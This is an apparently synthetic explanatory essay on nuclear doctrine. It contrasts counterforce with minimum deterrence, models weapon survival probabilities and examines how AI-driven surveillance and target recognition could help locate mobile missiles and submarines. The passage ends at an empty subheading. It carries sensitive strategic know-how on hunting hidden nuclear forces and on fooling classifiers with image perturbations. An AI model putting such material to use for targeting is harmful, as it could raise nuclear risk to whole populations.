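# Counterforce, Minimum Deterrence and the Use of AI in Nuclear Forces

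## What counterforce and minimum deterrence require of a nuclear force

A nuclear doctrine is a state's ideas about what its nuclear weapons are for, what they would hit and when it would fire them. The nine states with nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) differ a good deal over targets. Counterforce means aiming at an enemy's military forces, above all its nuclear weapons and their command system. Countervalue means aiming at what an enemy society values, such as cities and industry. Minimum deterrence means relying on a small force that can survive an attack and still inflict damage no attacker would accept, usually on countervalue targets.

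Artificial intelligence (AI) could help a state with either approach, but the tasks differ. For counterforce, a state has to find weapons that an enemy is working hard to hide, while for minimum deterrence it mostly has to be sure that some of its own weapons would survive an attack and that an order to fire would reach them.

### Striking second

Deterrence by retaliation is a threat to punish an attack after it has come. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argued that most Western commentators of the 1950s were badly wrong to assume that two states with hydrogen bombs would deter each other more or less automatically. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, examined a journalist's claim that ten obsolete bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. He estimated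 that even if the bombers stood at ten separate places, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the crater, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving a Soviet attack.

A nuclear force should therefore be measured by what would survive a first strike, which is an attack on an enemy that has not yet used its nuclear weapons. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after such an attack, and Wohlstetter listed six hurdles to it. The force has to run for years in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents. It has to survive the attack. Someone has to decide to retaliate and get the order to the crews. The weapons then have to reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy targets that may have shelters of their own. Failure at any hurdle undermines the retaliation, and the attacker can concentrate on the one where the defender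 is weakest.

Strategic stability is a condition in which no side gains by striking first, even in a crisis. Thomas Schelling (1980) explained it with gunfighters in the Old West in *Surprise Attack and Disarmament*, first published in 1959. Either man can kill the other, but whoever draws first lives, so both have a reason to draw. If each could count on living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by drawing first. Schelling had earlier asked, in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), whether a small chance of war could grow, even between two rational players, simply because each fears what the other fears.

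Schelling thought that 200 bombers safe from attack might be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 per cent chance of survival. He thought the most reassuring weapon was a well-hidden one that could destroy only cities, since its owner would have no reason to use it early. The alarming weapons, in his view, were those too exposed to survive an attack and those so specialised for destroying enemy missiles that they would lose most of their value once the missiles were gone. He suggested that the US Navy, while searching hard for ways to detect submarines, should hope that none existed. He conceded that most weapons fall somewhere between the reassuring and alarming types.

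Vulnerability also shortens the time leaders have to decide. A state that doubts its force would survive an attack may adopt launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an incoming attack but before it lands. A state with a safer force can ride out an attack and then decide whether to retaliate, which makes a false alarm far less dangerous.

### The Navy's case for a small force

The US Navy had reached a similar view by another route. It also had a budget interest in that view, because it was developing Polaris, a nuclear ballistic missile for launch from missile submarines (SSBNs). The founding statement of minimum deterrence is the Navy's *Adaptation of the National Military Posture to the era of Nuclear Parity*, a top-secret memorandum of 3 December 1957 from Rear Admiral Roy Johnson's planning group. Johnson's analysts preferred a guaranteed tenth, or even a hundredth,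 of the bomber force's striking power to all of it in its existing, insecure state. They gave low priority to "blunting", the destruction of Soviet weapons before launch, because they expected it to work only if the Soviets blundered.

*How Much is Enough?* (William Burr, 2009), a collection of declassified documents, traces how the Navy used the idea. The 1957 analysts held that ten delivered weapons would cause a quarter as many casualties as the first hundred, so extra weapons added less and less deterrence. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, argued for a force mainly of about 40 Polaris submarines with 16 missiles each. He worried that forces built to shoot quickly on uncertain intelligence could start "a war which would not otherwise occur". Burke admitted that striking Soviet cities and centres of government would kill a great many people. But he maintained that the Air Force's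 plan would kill more, because attacks on military bases required powerful weapons exploding at ground level, which produce far more fallout.

Nobody settled how many weapons "minimum" meant. Burke's fleet would have carried 640 missiles. Officials told President Eisenhower's budget director that Polaris could destroy 232 targets, enough to destroy all of Russia. Robert McNamara, years after serving as defence secretary, put the number needed at 400 weapons. The Navy also accepted that if each side could reliably destroy the other, the nuclear threat would no longer stop smaller wars, and the United States would need much stronger conventional forces.

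### Counterforce and damage limitation

The Air Force's Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers, had always aimed at Soviet military bases. But according to *The End of Overkill?* (Friedman, Preble and Fay, 2013), a Cato Institute paper that argues for a submarine-only arsenal, Air Force leaders resisted limited nuclear attacks until 1960. They then adopted a doctrine of destroying Soviet forces while sparing cities where possible, because Polaris threatened their mission and they needed a job that submarines could not do. Counterforce and minimum deterrence were therefore each tied to a weapon and a military service, which is a reason to check the arguments for both carefully but doesn't make either of them wrong.

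The best rationale for counterforce is damage limitation, which means reducing the harm an enemy can do by destroying its weapons before launch or intercepting them afterwards. In the 1961 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, McNamara asked for forces that could absorb a Soviet attack, strike back at the bomber bases and missile sites the Soviet Union had not yet used, and still hold enough in reserve to destroy Soviet cities. By his figures, this takes much more than retaliation alone, since only 200 of the 1,200 to 1,700 aim points on the target list for 1965 were urban or industrial.

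McNamara also compared his force with a larger one that the services wanted, at about $10 billion more over five years. Here are his middle estimates for 1967:

| Expected destruction after a Soviet attack | McNamara's force | The services' force |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial floor space in large cities | 79% | 79% |
| Hardened missile sites | 7% | 25% |

The extra money did not increase the damage to cities, and it still left three-quarters of hardened sites standing. These estimates assume a well-executed Soviet surprise attack, so an American first strike would have done better. Missiles have also become much more accurate, as Friedman and colleagues stress, and fixed concrete silos now offer less protection. Schelling had foreseen that once an attacker can destroy anything it can locate, the defender must rely on movement and concealment. The difficult targets for counterforce are now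 submarines and mobile launchers (vehicles that carry and fire ballistic missiles). Finding them requires intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the collection and analysis of information about an enemy.

### The positions in between

McNamara advised Kennedy against two extremes, minimum deterrence and a "full first strike capability", meaning forces so large and effective that they could leave the Soviet Union unable to do severe damage in return. He argued that minimum deterrence would leave the United States with nothing useful to do if war broke out by accident, and would weaken its promise to defend allies. He thought a full first-strike capability would cost too much, would push the Soviet Union into an arms race and was "almost certainly infeasible", since the United States could not destroy missile submarines at sea. Friedman and colleagues report that government analysts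 of the time thought a disarming strike would probably succeed. The two judgements are compatible if the analysts were considering the few missiles the Soviet Union then had, while McNamara was planning for the middle of the decade.

Assured retaliation is the closest posture to minimum deterrence, with the same purpose but a larger margin for bad luck. McNamara called his version "assured destruction". In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* of 1967, he said that the United States had to plan for the worst plausible case and be able to destroy the attacker as a functioning society even after absorbing a full attack on its forces, command system and cities. Such pessimistic planning leads to a big arsenal even when the aim is modest.

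Flexible response is closer to counterforce. The US Army developed it in the late 1950s, reasoning that nobody would believe a threat to start a suicidal nuclear war over a border incident, so leaders needed smaller responses, beginning with conventional ones. RAND and the Air Force extended this reasoning to nuclear strikes. McNamara made their version public in June 1962 at Ann Arbor, Michigan, in a speech that became known as the "No Cities" speech. He said that the main objective in a nuclear war should be "destruction of the enemy's forces, not of his civilian population". He soon played the idea down, but planning for limited strikes continued. Payne and Costlow (2023) argue in *Back to the Future* that a 1974 presidential directive set the framework that every later US administration has kept.

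These positions overlap because the same weapons serve several of them. McNamara's December 1964 memorandum to President Johnson, which the National Security Archive publishes as *Intolerable Punishment to Any Industrialized Nation*, divided US forces into "assured destruction" and "damage limiting" portions, with missiles and bombers in both. In a later *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he admitted that building forces for assured destruction would also provide a substantial damage-limiting capability.

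### What a state declares, plans and builds

Declared policy is what a state says it would do with its nuclear weapons. In a no-first-use pledge, for example, a state promises to use them only after a nuclear attack. Employment plans are the usually secret instructions that assign weapons to targets. Posture is how a state builds and deploys its weapons and how ready it keeps them.

A state's public rationale, war plans and force posture can differ, as they did in the United States around 1960. Friedman and colleagues describe a public rationale of retaliation: with bombers, land-based missiles and submarines together, some weapons would always survive a Soviet attack. Strategic Air Command (SAC), however, planned to strike first and catch Soviet bombers on the ground, so a Soviet analyst who relied only on public statements would have misjudged the danger. SAC's posture suited its plan better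 than the public rationale, since its leaders resisted putting bombers in hardened shelters and preferred to have them take off at the first sign of trouble. Burr recounts that the first unified US war plan assigned more than 3,200 weapons to over a thousand targets, most of them connected with Soviet nuclear forces.

Size is a poor guide to doctrine too. Pakistan's arsenal is small by American or Russian standards, but James Acton's *Technology, Doctrine, and the Risk of Nuclear War* describes its missile programme as centred on short-range weapons to offset India's conventional strength. That battlefield role falls well outside minimum deterrence. A small force may also not be a reliable deterrent. Schelling imagined a defender who needs 100 missiles left after an attack, and an attacker whose missiles each have an even chance of destroying one of the defender's. To leave fewer than 100,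 the attacker needs a little over 200 missiles against a force of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800, because each doubling of the defender's force requires another shot at every target. This calculation applies only to missiles whose positions the attacker knows, so a state that wants to keep its force small has to hide it well.

Targeting military sites also doesn't necessarily mean planning a disarming strike. McNamara's 1961 force was meant to hit Soviet bases after a Soviet attack, and in the document describing it he rejected the first-strike alternative. But an enemy can't see that intention. In his later memorandum to Johnson, McNamara wrote that the Soviet Union seemed to view US forces as a potential first-strike threat, just as Washington viewed Soviet forces.

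### Command systems and the meaning of "AI"

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system that warns leaders, informs them and carries their orders. It includes satellites and radars that watch for launches, command posts where officials confer, and the links that carry authentic orders to silos, aircraft and submarines. Wohlstetter's third hurdle, making and communicating the decision, is an NC3 problem, and he saw that it is greatest for the forces that are best hidden. An attacker can jam long-distance signals or destroy communication centres, and a submarine that survives is useless if orders can't reach it. This also makes NC3 a tempting counterforce target. McNamara's response in 1961 included using 20 aircraft as flying command posts.

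People writing about nuclear forces use "AI" for several technologies that fail in different ways. The oldest is rule-based automation, in which engineers write every instruction in advance, such as to sound an alarm if two sensors agree. Militaries have used it since the 1950s. It is predictable but cannot handle situations its designers did not foresee. Machine learning systems instead derive their rules from examples. Image recognition software, for instance, can learn from labelled photographs to identify missile vehicles in new ones, but it can fail when the new photographs differ from the old. Large language models learn from vast amounts of text to generate new text. They can summarise reports, write code, compare plans and, when connected to other software, carry out long tasks on their own. Their mistakes often read as smoothly as their correct answers.

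These labels do not determine how much authority a machine has. A crude rule-based system could fire a weapon, while an advanced language model might only edit a briefing. Much of the military interest is in decision-support systems, which organise information, make predictions or recommend actions to a human who decides. Their typical danger is automation bias, where people accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

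The uses a state would have for AI depend on which tasks its doctrine makes difficult. The gradings below are judgements based on the purpose of each doctrine, and real states combine elements of different doctrines.

| Task | Minimum deterrence | Assured retaliation | Flexible response | Counterforce for damage limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find enemy weapons | Low: cities and industry stay put | Low | Medium to high, depending on the targets leaders want | Very high, and continuous for anything that moves |
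| Protect one's own | Very high: with few weapons, every loss counts | Very high | High: reserves have to last through a long war | High, though less so for a state that means to strike first |
| Warn of attack | Low to medium if the force can ride out an attack; high if it can't | Medium | High: the reply depends on the size and source of the attack | High: enemy weapons may leave before they can be hit |
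| Plan strikes | Low: a short list that rarely changes | Medium | Very high: many options, with changes during a war | Very high: many targets and tight timing |
| Decide | Medium: one grave decision, with time to make it | Medium | Very high: repeated decisions under attack | Very high: minutes may matter |
| Retaliate | Very high: everything rests on it | Very high | High, in controlled portions | High, as a reserve threat against cities |

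## How a doctrine's goal sets the value of better information

Simple arithmetic shows why counterforce needs much more information than minimum deterrence. Suppose a state has N nuclear weapons, and an attacker finds and destroys each one with probability p, independently of the others. On average, N(1 − p) weapons survive, and the chance that none survives is p^N.

The figures below are illustrative and do not describe a real arsenal. The last column is for a state that thinks it needs five surviving weapons to deter an attack.

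| Weapons (N) | Chance of losing each (p) | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that five or more survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.003% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% | under 0.001% |
| 20 | 0.90 | 2 | 12% | 4% |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% | under 0.001% |

### Disarming an enemy

An attacker that wants to escape retaliation altogether cares about the chance that nothing survives. Against 100 weapons, raising the chance of destroying each one from 90% to 95% halves the expected number of survivors, but the chance that none survive rises only from 0.003% to 0.6%. Going from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, raises the chance that none survive from 37% to 90%. An AI system that helped a state find 90% of its rival's launchers, up from half, would therefore do almost nothing for a disarming strike.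 McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reached the same conclusion. *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu, 2013) quotes him as writing that safety from thermonuclear weapons would take "a kill rate very near 100 per cent".

An attacker has to know where a weapon is at the moment of the strike, and the strike then has to destroy it. Strikes on fixed targets have become far more likely to succeed. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center policy brief by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, estimates that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance in 2017. If two warheads were aimed at each of 200 silos and every miss were independent, the 1985 strike would leave about 166 silos standing on average, and the modern one would leave two. With a third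 modern warhead per silo, the chance of destroying all 200 would be 82%.

Extra warheads don't help against a launcher the attacker hasn't located, unless the attacker bombards the whole area where the launcher might be. If the attacker knows where 95% of the launchers are, p cannot exceed 0.95 however good the missiles are, and the chance of destroying all of 100 launchers stays below 1%. So the limit on p is now the attacker's ability to locate launchers, which is the task for AI in ISR.

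Glaser and Fetter (2016) estimated how many of the roughly 20 Chinese silo-based missiles that could then reach the United States would survive a US first strike. Assuming that American intelligence had identified every silo, they put the chance that none would survive at 55% to 95%, and the chance that at most one would survive at 90% or more. Under the formula, the 55% to 95% range corresponds to a p of about 97% to 99.7%. But the chance of destroying a whole arsenal depends mostly on the weapons that are hardest to find. China also had about 25 mobile missiles with the range to hit American cities. If the attacker had a 90% chance of destroying each of these, which is purely a guess, the chance of destroying the whole force would drop to between 4% and 7%.

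### Limiting damage

An attacker that seeks only to limit damage cares about the expected number of surviving weapons. If it targets 100 weapons, raising the probability of destroying each one from 0.50 to 0.90 cuts the expected number that survive to retaliate from 50 to 10. Each weapon destroyed reduces the expected damage, so the attacker can benefit from AI that is good but not perfect.

People have long argued about whether such an improvement is worth having. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed the question in a 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy said the dominant view among academics is that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would mean little, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. US government policy has long reflected the other view,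 that losing two cities is hugely different from losing 20. Winter-Levy regards the choice between these views as political rather than technological.

Both sides have a point, because the value of destroying one more weapon depends on how many are left. McNamara's analysts estimated that 200 one-megaton warheads would kill 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry, and that further warheads would add little. An attacker who cuts the retaliation from 1,000 such warheads to 500 therefore gains almost nothing. Glaser and Fetter note that, by later estimates that counted fires as well as blast, only about 70 such warheads would kill a fifth of the Soviet population and 40 would kill a fifth of the American one. They place the threshold for meaningful damage limitation between 40 megatons on American cities and ten medium-sized warheads on ten cities. They chose the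 lower figure because the loss of power, communications and ports could do far more harm than the explosions.

Taking that lower figure as the goal, the two missions compare as follows, again with independent losses and one warhead per weapon:

| Weapons the defender has | p needed to leave ten survivors on average | p needed for a 90% chance of leaving none |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 90% | 99.9% |
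| 500 | 98% | 99.98% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 99.99% |

Limiting the damage from an arsenal of 20 weapons is far easier than disarming it. Against 1,000 weapons, limiting damage requires near-perfect information, as disarming does, so the two missions differ less in practice. This fits the conclusion of *Counterforce Revisited* (Fetter and Glaser, 2005) that counterforce was useless against the huge Soviet arsenal but that planning to limit damage might make sense against a small one under narrow conditions. By 2016, Fetter and Glaser had decided that the United States should give up trying to limit damage from China's arsenal, partly because they expected mobile missiles to defeat the attempt, but mostly because they thought the benefits were small and the risks of escalation large.

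Pimpale (2026) points out in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a state with better missile defence does not need as thorough a first strike. Suppose p is 0.90 against 100 weapons and interceptors stop nine in ten of the survivors. One warhead lands on average, and there is a 37% chance that none does, the same as if p were 0.99 with no defence. Nine in ten is a generous assumption. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect interceptors to do well against a lone missile but much worse against a barrage with decoys, which cost far less than interceptors.

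Ten surviving weapons could be plenty to deter an attack in a calm year but too few in a severe crisis, so an attack that leaves ten is not necessarily pointless. Glaser and Fetter think the leader faces a different decision in each case. A leader deciding whether to provoke a nuclear power compares the loss of cities with leaving things as they are, and hardly any prize is worth even one city. A leader who already believes that a massive attack is coming compares the possibility of suffering it with the certainty of suffering a smaller reply to a first strike.

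### What a small deterrent can afford to lose

A state that relies on minimum deterrence can tolerate losing most of its weapons if it starts with enough of them. If p, the chance that each weapon is destroyed, is 0.90, a state with 100 weapons loses 90 on average but still has a 98% chance of keeping at least five. A state with 20 weapons has a 4% chance of keeping that many. To have a 95% chance of keeping at least one weapon, a state with 100 can let p rise to about 0.97, while a state with 20 has to hold it to about 0.86.

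Lieber and Press (2016) argue that in the later Cold War, the number of targets and the limits of missile guidance virtually guaranteed that a disarming strike would fail. In the Belfer Center brief, they warn that arms control cuts leave an attacker with fewer targets to destroy. The formula supports them if p stays at 0.99, because cutting from 100 weapons to 20 then raises the chance of total loss from 37% to 82%. But a state that cuts N by scrapping its exposed silos and keeping its submarines probably lowers p too, and p matters far more.

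Modest improvements in hiding can make a defender much safer, whereas an attacker has to perfect its searching before it gains much. A state with 20 weapons that lowers p from 0.90 to 0.80 cuts its chance of losing all of them from 12% to about 1%. A defender whose p starts at 0.99 gains less, since lowering it to 0.98 still leaves a 67% chance of losing all 20.

### When weapons share a weakness

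The analysis so far assumes that weapons are lost independently, but real weapons often survive or are destroyed together. Suppose 100 weapons are split evenly among five submarines, and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and sinking each submarine. The expected number of surviving weapons is still ten, but the chance that none survives is now 59%, compared with 0.003% if all 100 were hidden separately. In the other 41% of cases, at least 20 weapons survive. N should therefore be the number of things an attacker has to find, not the number of warheads. The difference can be even greater for real submarines, since Winter-Levy says that one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

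The submarines may also share a weakness. The Belfer Center brief says that during parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. A noisy propeller design or a single route to the open ocean can expose a whole fleet. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an attacker has found such a flaw and can destroy all 100 weapons. Otherwise, it destroys each weapon with a probability of about 0.89. The average p is still 0.90 and ten weapons still survive on average, but the chance of losing all of them rises from 0.003% to 10%.

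The command system is the most obvious shared weakness of a nuclear force. *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg, 1985), a study of how well counterforce attacks might work, describes an attack on command and control as a possible way to cripple a nuclear force with far fewer weapons than hitting every launcher would take. This would give a state with a small arsenal a strong reason to use several kinds of weapon and several ways of sending orders, even if each one is no safer than the others.

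Errors on the attacker's side can cluster as well. If a single image-recognition model reads all of the satellite photographs, a disguise that fools it once will probably fool it repeatedly. Suppose a system normally achieves a p of 0.99 against 100 launchers, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the defender has found such a disguise and half the launchers survive. The chance of destroying every launcher falls only from 37% to 33%, but the expected number of survivors rises from one to almost six. An attacker hoping to limit damage would badly underestimate its risk and would have no sign of the error until the defender retaliated.

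### Neither side knows p

Before ordering a disarming strike, a president would have to trust the planners' value for p. Lalwani asks whether any president would believe that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, and she and Winter-Levy stress that nobody can test such a strike in advance. To be 95% confident that p is at least 0.99, an attacker would need about 300 realistic trials in a row without a failure, and for 0.999 it would need about 3,000. Tracking launchers in peacetime provides some of this evidence, but an attacker has no record of the launchers it has never seen. Its count of launchers, N, may be wrong for the same reason, and missing a single launcher would make the strike fail even if it destroyed every launcher on the list.

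Leitenberg thought most estimates of American missile losses in a Soviet attack were greatly exaggerated, because they ignored uncertainties such as how reliable and accurate missiles would be when hundreds were launched together. The same uncertainties applied to an American strike on Soviet missiles.

China relied on this kind of doubt for decades. Wu calls it "first strike uncertainty", the chance that a state that strikes first will suffer retaliation, and asks how much of it is enough. In 1971 Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, told colleagues that the United States had some ability to disarm China. By 1974 an American intelligence estimate credited China with a modest but credible ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union. The difference was that China had deployed about 25 DF-3s, mobile missiles that needed liquid fuel, a convoy of service trucks and four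 hours of preparation.

Wu finds that Chinese leaders were not convinced until the mid-1980s, about ten years after Washington and Moscow. They knew that few of their missile units could launch without help from outside technicians. Foreign analysts could see that China had deployed missiles but not whether the crews could fire them, so they assumed the worst. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) later modelled a Soviet strike on China in 1984 and American strikes in 2000 and 2010, and found China's retaliation "far from assured" in all three cases. Wu infers that China needs very little certainty that it could retaliate to feel that it can deter an attack.

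This is good evidence that a crude, partly working force can change a rival's estimates. It is weaker evidence that the uncertainty prevented a war, because neither superpower attacked China in the years before 1974 either, when China and both superpowers thought China could not retaliate effectively.

Wu considers the gap in perceptions healthy, because each side overrates the other's ability to retaliate and so holds back. But Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that the more a state fears for its second-strike capability, the more attractive it will find risky forms of automation. Horowitz (2026) expects states that are confident in their retaliatory forces to be less likely to integrate AI in dangerous ways. A defender that wrongly believes p is 0.99 may therefore take those risks even when its rival, also wrongly, believes p is 0.80 and has no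 intention of attacking.

### How many survivors are enough

Leaders have to judge what the formulas' results mean for deterrence. Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, held that a 5% chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but reassuring the Europeans took 95%. By Healey's standard, an attacker with a 99.9% chance of destroying each of 100 weapons should still hesitate, because there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one survives. That chance would be far too low to reassure allies who depend on those weapons for protection.

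Some strategists have doubted that surviving weapons would be used. According to Leitenberg, Paul Nitze, a long-serving American official, feared that the Soviet Union could destroy most US land-based missiles with a small part of its own force. Washington might then hold its fire, knowing that the remaining Soviet missiles could destroy American cities. Bundy and the physicist Richard Garwin were among those who replied that no Soviet leader could count on such restraint. Their argument seems the stronger one for a state contemplating an attack, since it would suffer retaliation if it were wrong, but the defender may still worry about the situation Nitze described.

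Soviet leaders may have had the same worry with a far larger arsenal, which eventually exceeded 10,000 strategic warheads. Long (2025) argues in *Variable MADness*, using Russian and Western archives, that by the early 1980s they feared losing their assured ability to retaliate, because American missiles were growing more accurate and Soviet submarines remained easy to find. A reader commenting on the essay disagrees, writing that Soviet leaders could easily have kept an adequate deterrent and were afraid that the United States would believe it could fight and win a nuclear war. On this account, they spent so heavily because they wanted parity with the United States, which costs much more than having enough weapons left to retaliate.

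## Using AI to find and strike an enemy's nuclear weapons

Counterforce creates the strongest demand for AI in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), because an attacker has to know where the enemy's weapons are when it strikes. AI could make a bigger difference against mobile launchers and missile submarines than against silos, because American satellites have been able to photograph silos since the 1960s and modern missiles can usually destroy them.

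### From detection to strike

An attacker has to complete a series of steps to destroy a hidden weapon, and AI speeds up some of them far more than others.

| Step | What AI can speed up | What else sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Detect an object | Sorting through images, radar returns and sound recordings | Weather, darkness, the range of the sensors and how many there are |
| Identify it as a weapon | Comparing it with known examples | Image quality and the enemy's disguises |
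| Keep track of it | Combining sightings and predicting movement | Gaps in sensor coverage |
| Pass on its location | Choosing a weapon and preparing its instructions | Communication links and human approval |
| Strike it | Very little | Flight time, accuracy and the number of warheads |
| Check the result | Comparing images from before and after | How soon a sensor can see the target again |

In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, Bracken (2020) expects the largest gains to come from linking these steps. He describes a system in which drones, satellites, hacked computers and informers repeatedly observe the same target. AI would direct the sensors, extract the target's position from the data and pass it to a weapon. He doubts that any single technology, such as a better satellite, would be enough.

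Some delays would remain even with perfect software. Suppose analysts need 30 minutes to find a launcher in the data and get its location to a missile crew, and the missile then flies for another 30 minutes. The launcher has an hour to drive away. If AI cuts the analysts' time to one minute, the launcher has 31 minutes, which roughly halves the stretch of road where it might be. On open ground, the possible area grows with the square of the time, so it shrinks to about a quarter. Faster software would then gain the attacker almost nothing, because the missile's flight takes up 30 of the remaining 31 minutes.

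Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and cruise missiles would take hours to reach nuclear forces inside Russia or China, according to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024). An attacker could in principle redirect a missile in flight, but the United States has avoided this because an enemy might interfere with the signal or even divert the warhead. The alternative is a barrage covering every place a mobile launcher could have reached. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take several to a dozen warheads for each launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen for one that can choose between roads or leave them.

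Against 100 launchers, that means several hundred to several thousand warheads. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range forces until February 2026, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. An attacker could use fewer warheads by firing from closer in. Pimpale notes that a submarine's missile on a low, fast path could cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes. Faster analysis would help an attacker with such missiles more, because analysis would take up a larger share of the total time needed to strike.

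### How well machine learning can pick out a launcher

The US military has worked on automated target recognition for years. Fetter and Sankaran describe Project Maven, which began in 2017 and used algorithms to pick out targets in drone footage from Iraq and Syria. They also describe a later research effort to spot signs that North Korea or another adversary was preparing to launch a nuclear missile. Automation is attractive because satellites produce far more images than people can examine.

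Launchers are very rare compared with the vehicles that resemble them. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that software that mistakes only 0.01% of other vehicles for launchers could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one, which implies about a million trucks, buses and other vehicles per launcher. An attacker trying to hit 100 launchers would also have about 10,000 false targets on its list.

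A second check with the same error rate would cut the 100 false targets per launcher to 0.01 if its errors were independent of the first check's. But a truck that looks like a launcher in one photograph will probably look like one in the next, so the attacker needs a different kind of evidence, such as radio signals or a record of where the vehicle came from. This is a good reason to take Bracken's emphasis on combined sensors seriously.

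The accuracy a program reports can also be wrong. Fetter and Sankaran describe a US Air Force experiment with a program trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an angle. When the Air Force tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was correct about 25% of the time but reported a 90% success rate. A planner who trusted the program would have set p in the survivor formulas to 0.90 when it was about 0.25.

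An enemy can cause such failures deliberately. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify it. Changes designed to fool one network often fool others, so an enemy could develop them on a substitute model without seeing the attacker's software. In 2020 researchers defeated 13 recently proposed defences against such changes. Fetter and Sankaran add that no known way of fooling a network always works either. They conclude that a technologically mature and determined adversary can, for now, offset the threat that machine learning poses to its nuclear forces.

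Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, mentions sceptics' warning that early algorithms were easy to fool, but argues that machine learning is best at finding faint patterns in noise, and that more data and faster processors will keep making it harder for crews to hide. Some of Fetter and Sankaran's evidence is out of date, since they cite a 2020 study that called continued progress in deep learning economically and technically unsustainable, and progress has been rapid since then. Their point about testing holds up better. Russia and China may never use all their countermeasures in a peacetime exercise, which would leave an attacker with no examples for training its software or measuring its accuracy. Edward Geist, whose argument appears in Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*,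 goes further and thinks AI may help the side trying to deceive.

### Mobile launchers

In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, and nobody has confirmed that they destroyed even one. This is the standard evidence that mobile launchers are almost impossible to find, but *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) argues that it is a misleading precedent for nuclear missiles. American intelligence had not mapped the Scuds' launch sites and hiding places before the war. The Iraqis sent orders by landline and courier, which suits conventional missiles better than nuclear ones, because leaders want close and rapid control of nuclear weapons. A Scud weighs less than half as much as a large mobile nuclear missile. American aircraft also had to locate a launcher precisely to bomb it, whereas an approximate position is enough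 for a nuclear strike. Finally, American commanders took few risks to stop missiles that could not reach the United States.

Long and Green consider the Cold War a better guide. In July 1985, the year the Soviet Union deployed its SS-25 road-mobile missile, President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to attack mobile targets. According to a declassified history by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the United States had to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75% of the Soviet mobile force. That standard was for limiting damage, and a disarming strike would need to destroy far more.

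The United States tried to find Soviet mobile missiles mostly by intercepting communications. A mobile missile travels with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, and the crews talk to each other and to headquarters. Over months or years, intercepted messages and satellite photographs could show which roads and sites each unit used. A launcher weighing around 100 tons can't use every road, which further limited where it could be. The United States also began developing a stealthy drone to watch the launchers continuously, but cancelled it when the Cold War ended.

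It is hard to say how well this worked. Much of Long and Green's evidence is only suggestive. It includes two pages on the subject that NSA censors removed and a Russian officer's summary of Western press reports about intercepted signals from rail-mobile missiles. Long and Green claim only that American intelligence was much better than most experts believed, and they take no position on whether a first strike would have succeeded at any particular time. They make a stronger case that the tools have improved since 1991. Their examples include stealthy drones that have flown over Iran and Pakistan, a system developed for Iraq that locates a transmitter by combining signals from the ground, aircraft and satellites, and ground sensors small enough to disguise as rocks.

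*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues from the same trends that concealment protects nuclear forces less well than it did. In his later paper, Press lists more kinds of sensor platform, more kinds of signal, better resolution with more continuous coverage, faster processing with AI, and the prospect of quantum sensors. In their most concrete analysis, Lieber and Press estimate how many of North Korea's roads remote sensors could cover. *Article Review 88* (Ludvik, 2017) calls this analysis impressive but points to a footnote where Lieber and Press concede that the results don't apply directly to much bigger countries such as Russia and China.

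North Korea is not an easy target either. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that North Korea had deployed ten or fewer intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). 38 North's *Does North Korea Really Have So Few ICBMs?* (2025) found the number surprisingly low, given 17 to 21 apparently complete mobile ICBM launchers and at least 27 more that seemed to be in production. According to 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026), the country also has over 200 launchers for shorter-range missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. An attacker would have to decide how many of these to count as nuclear.

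#### The coverage and cost of radar satellites

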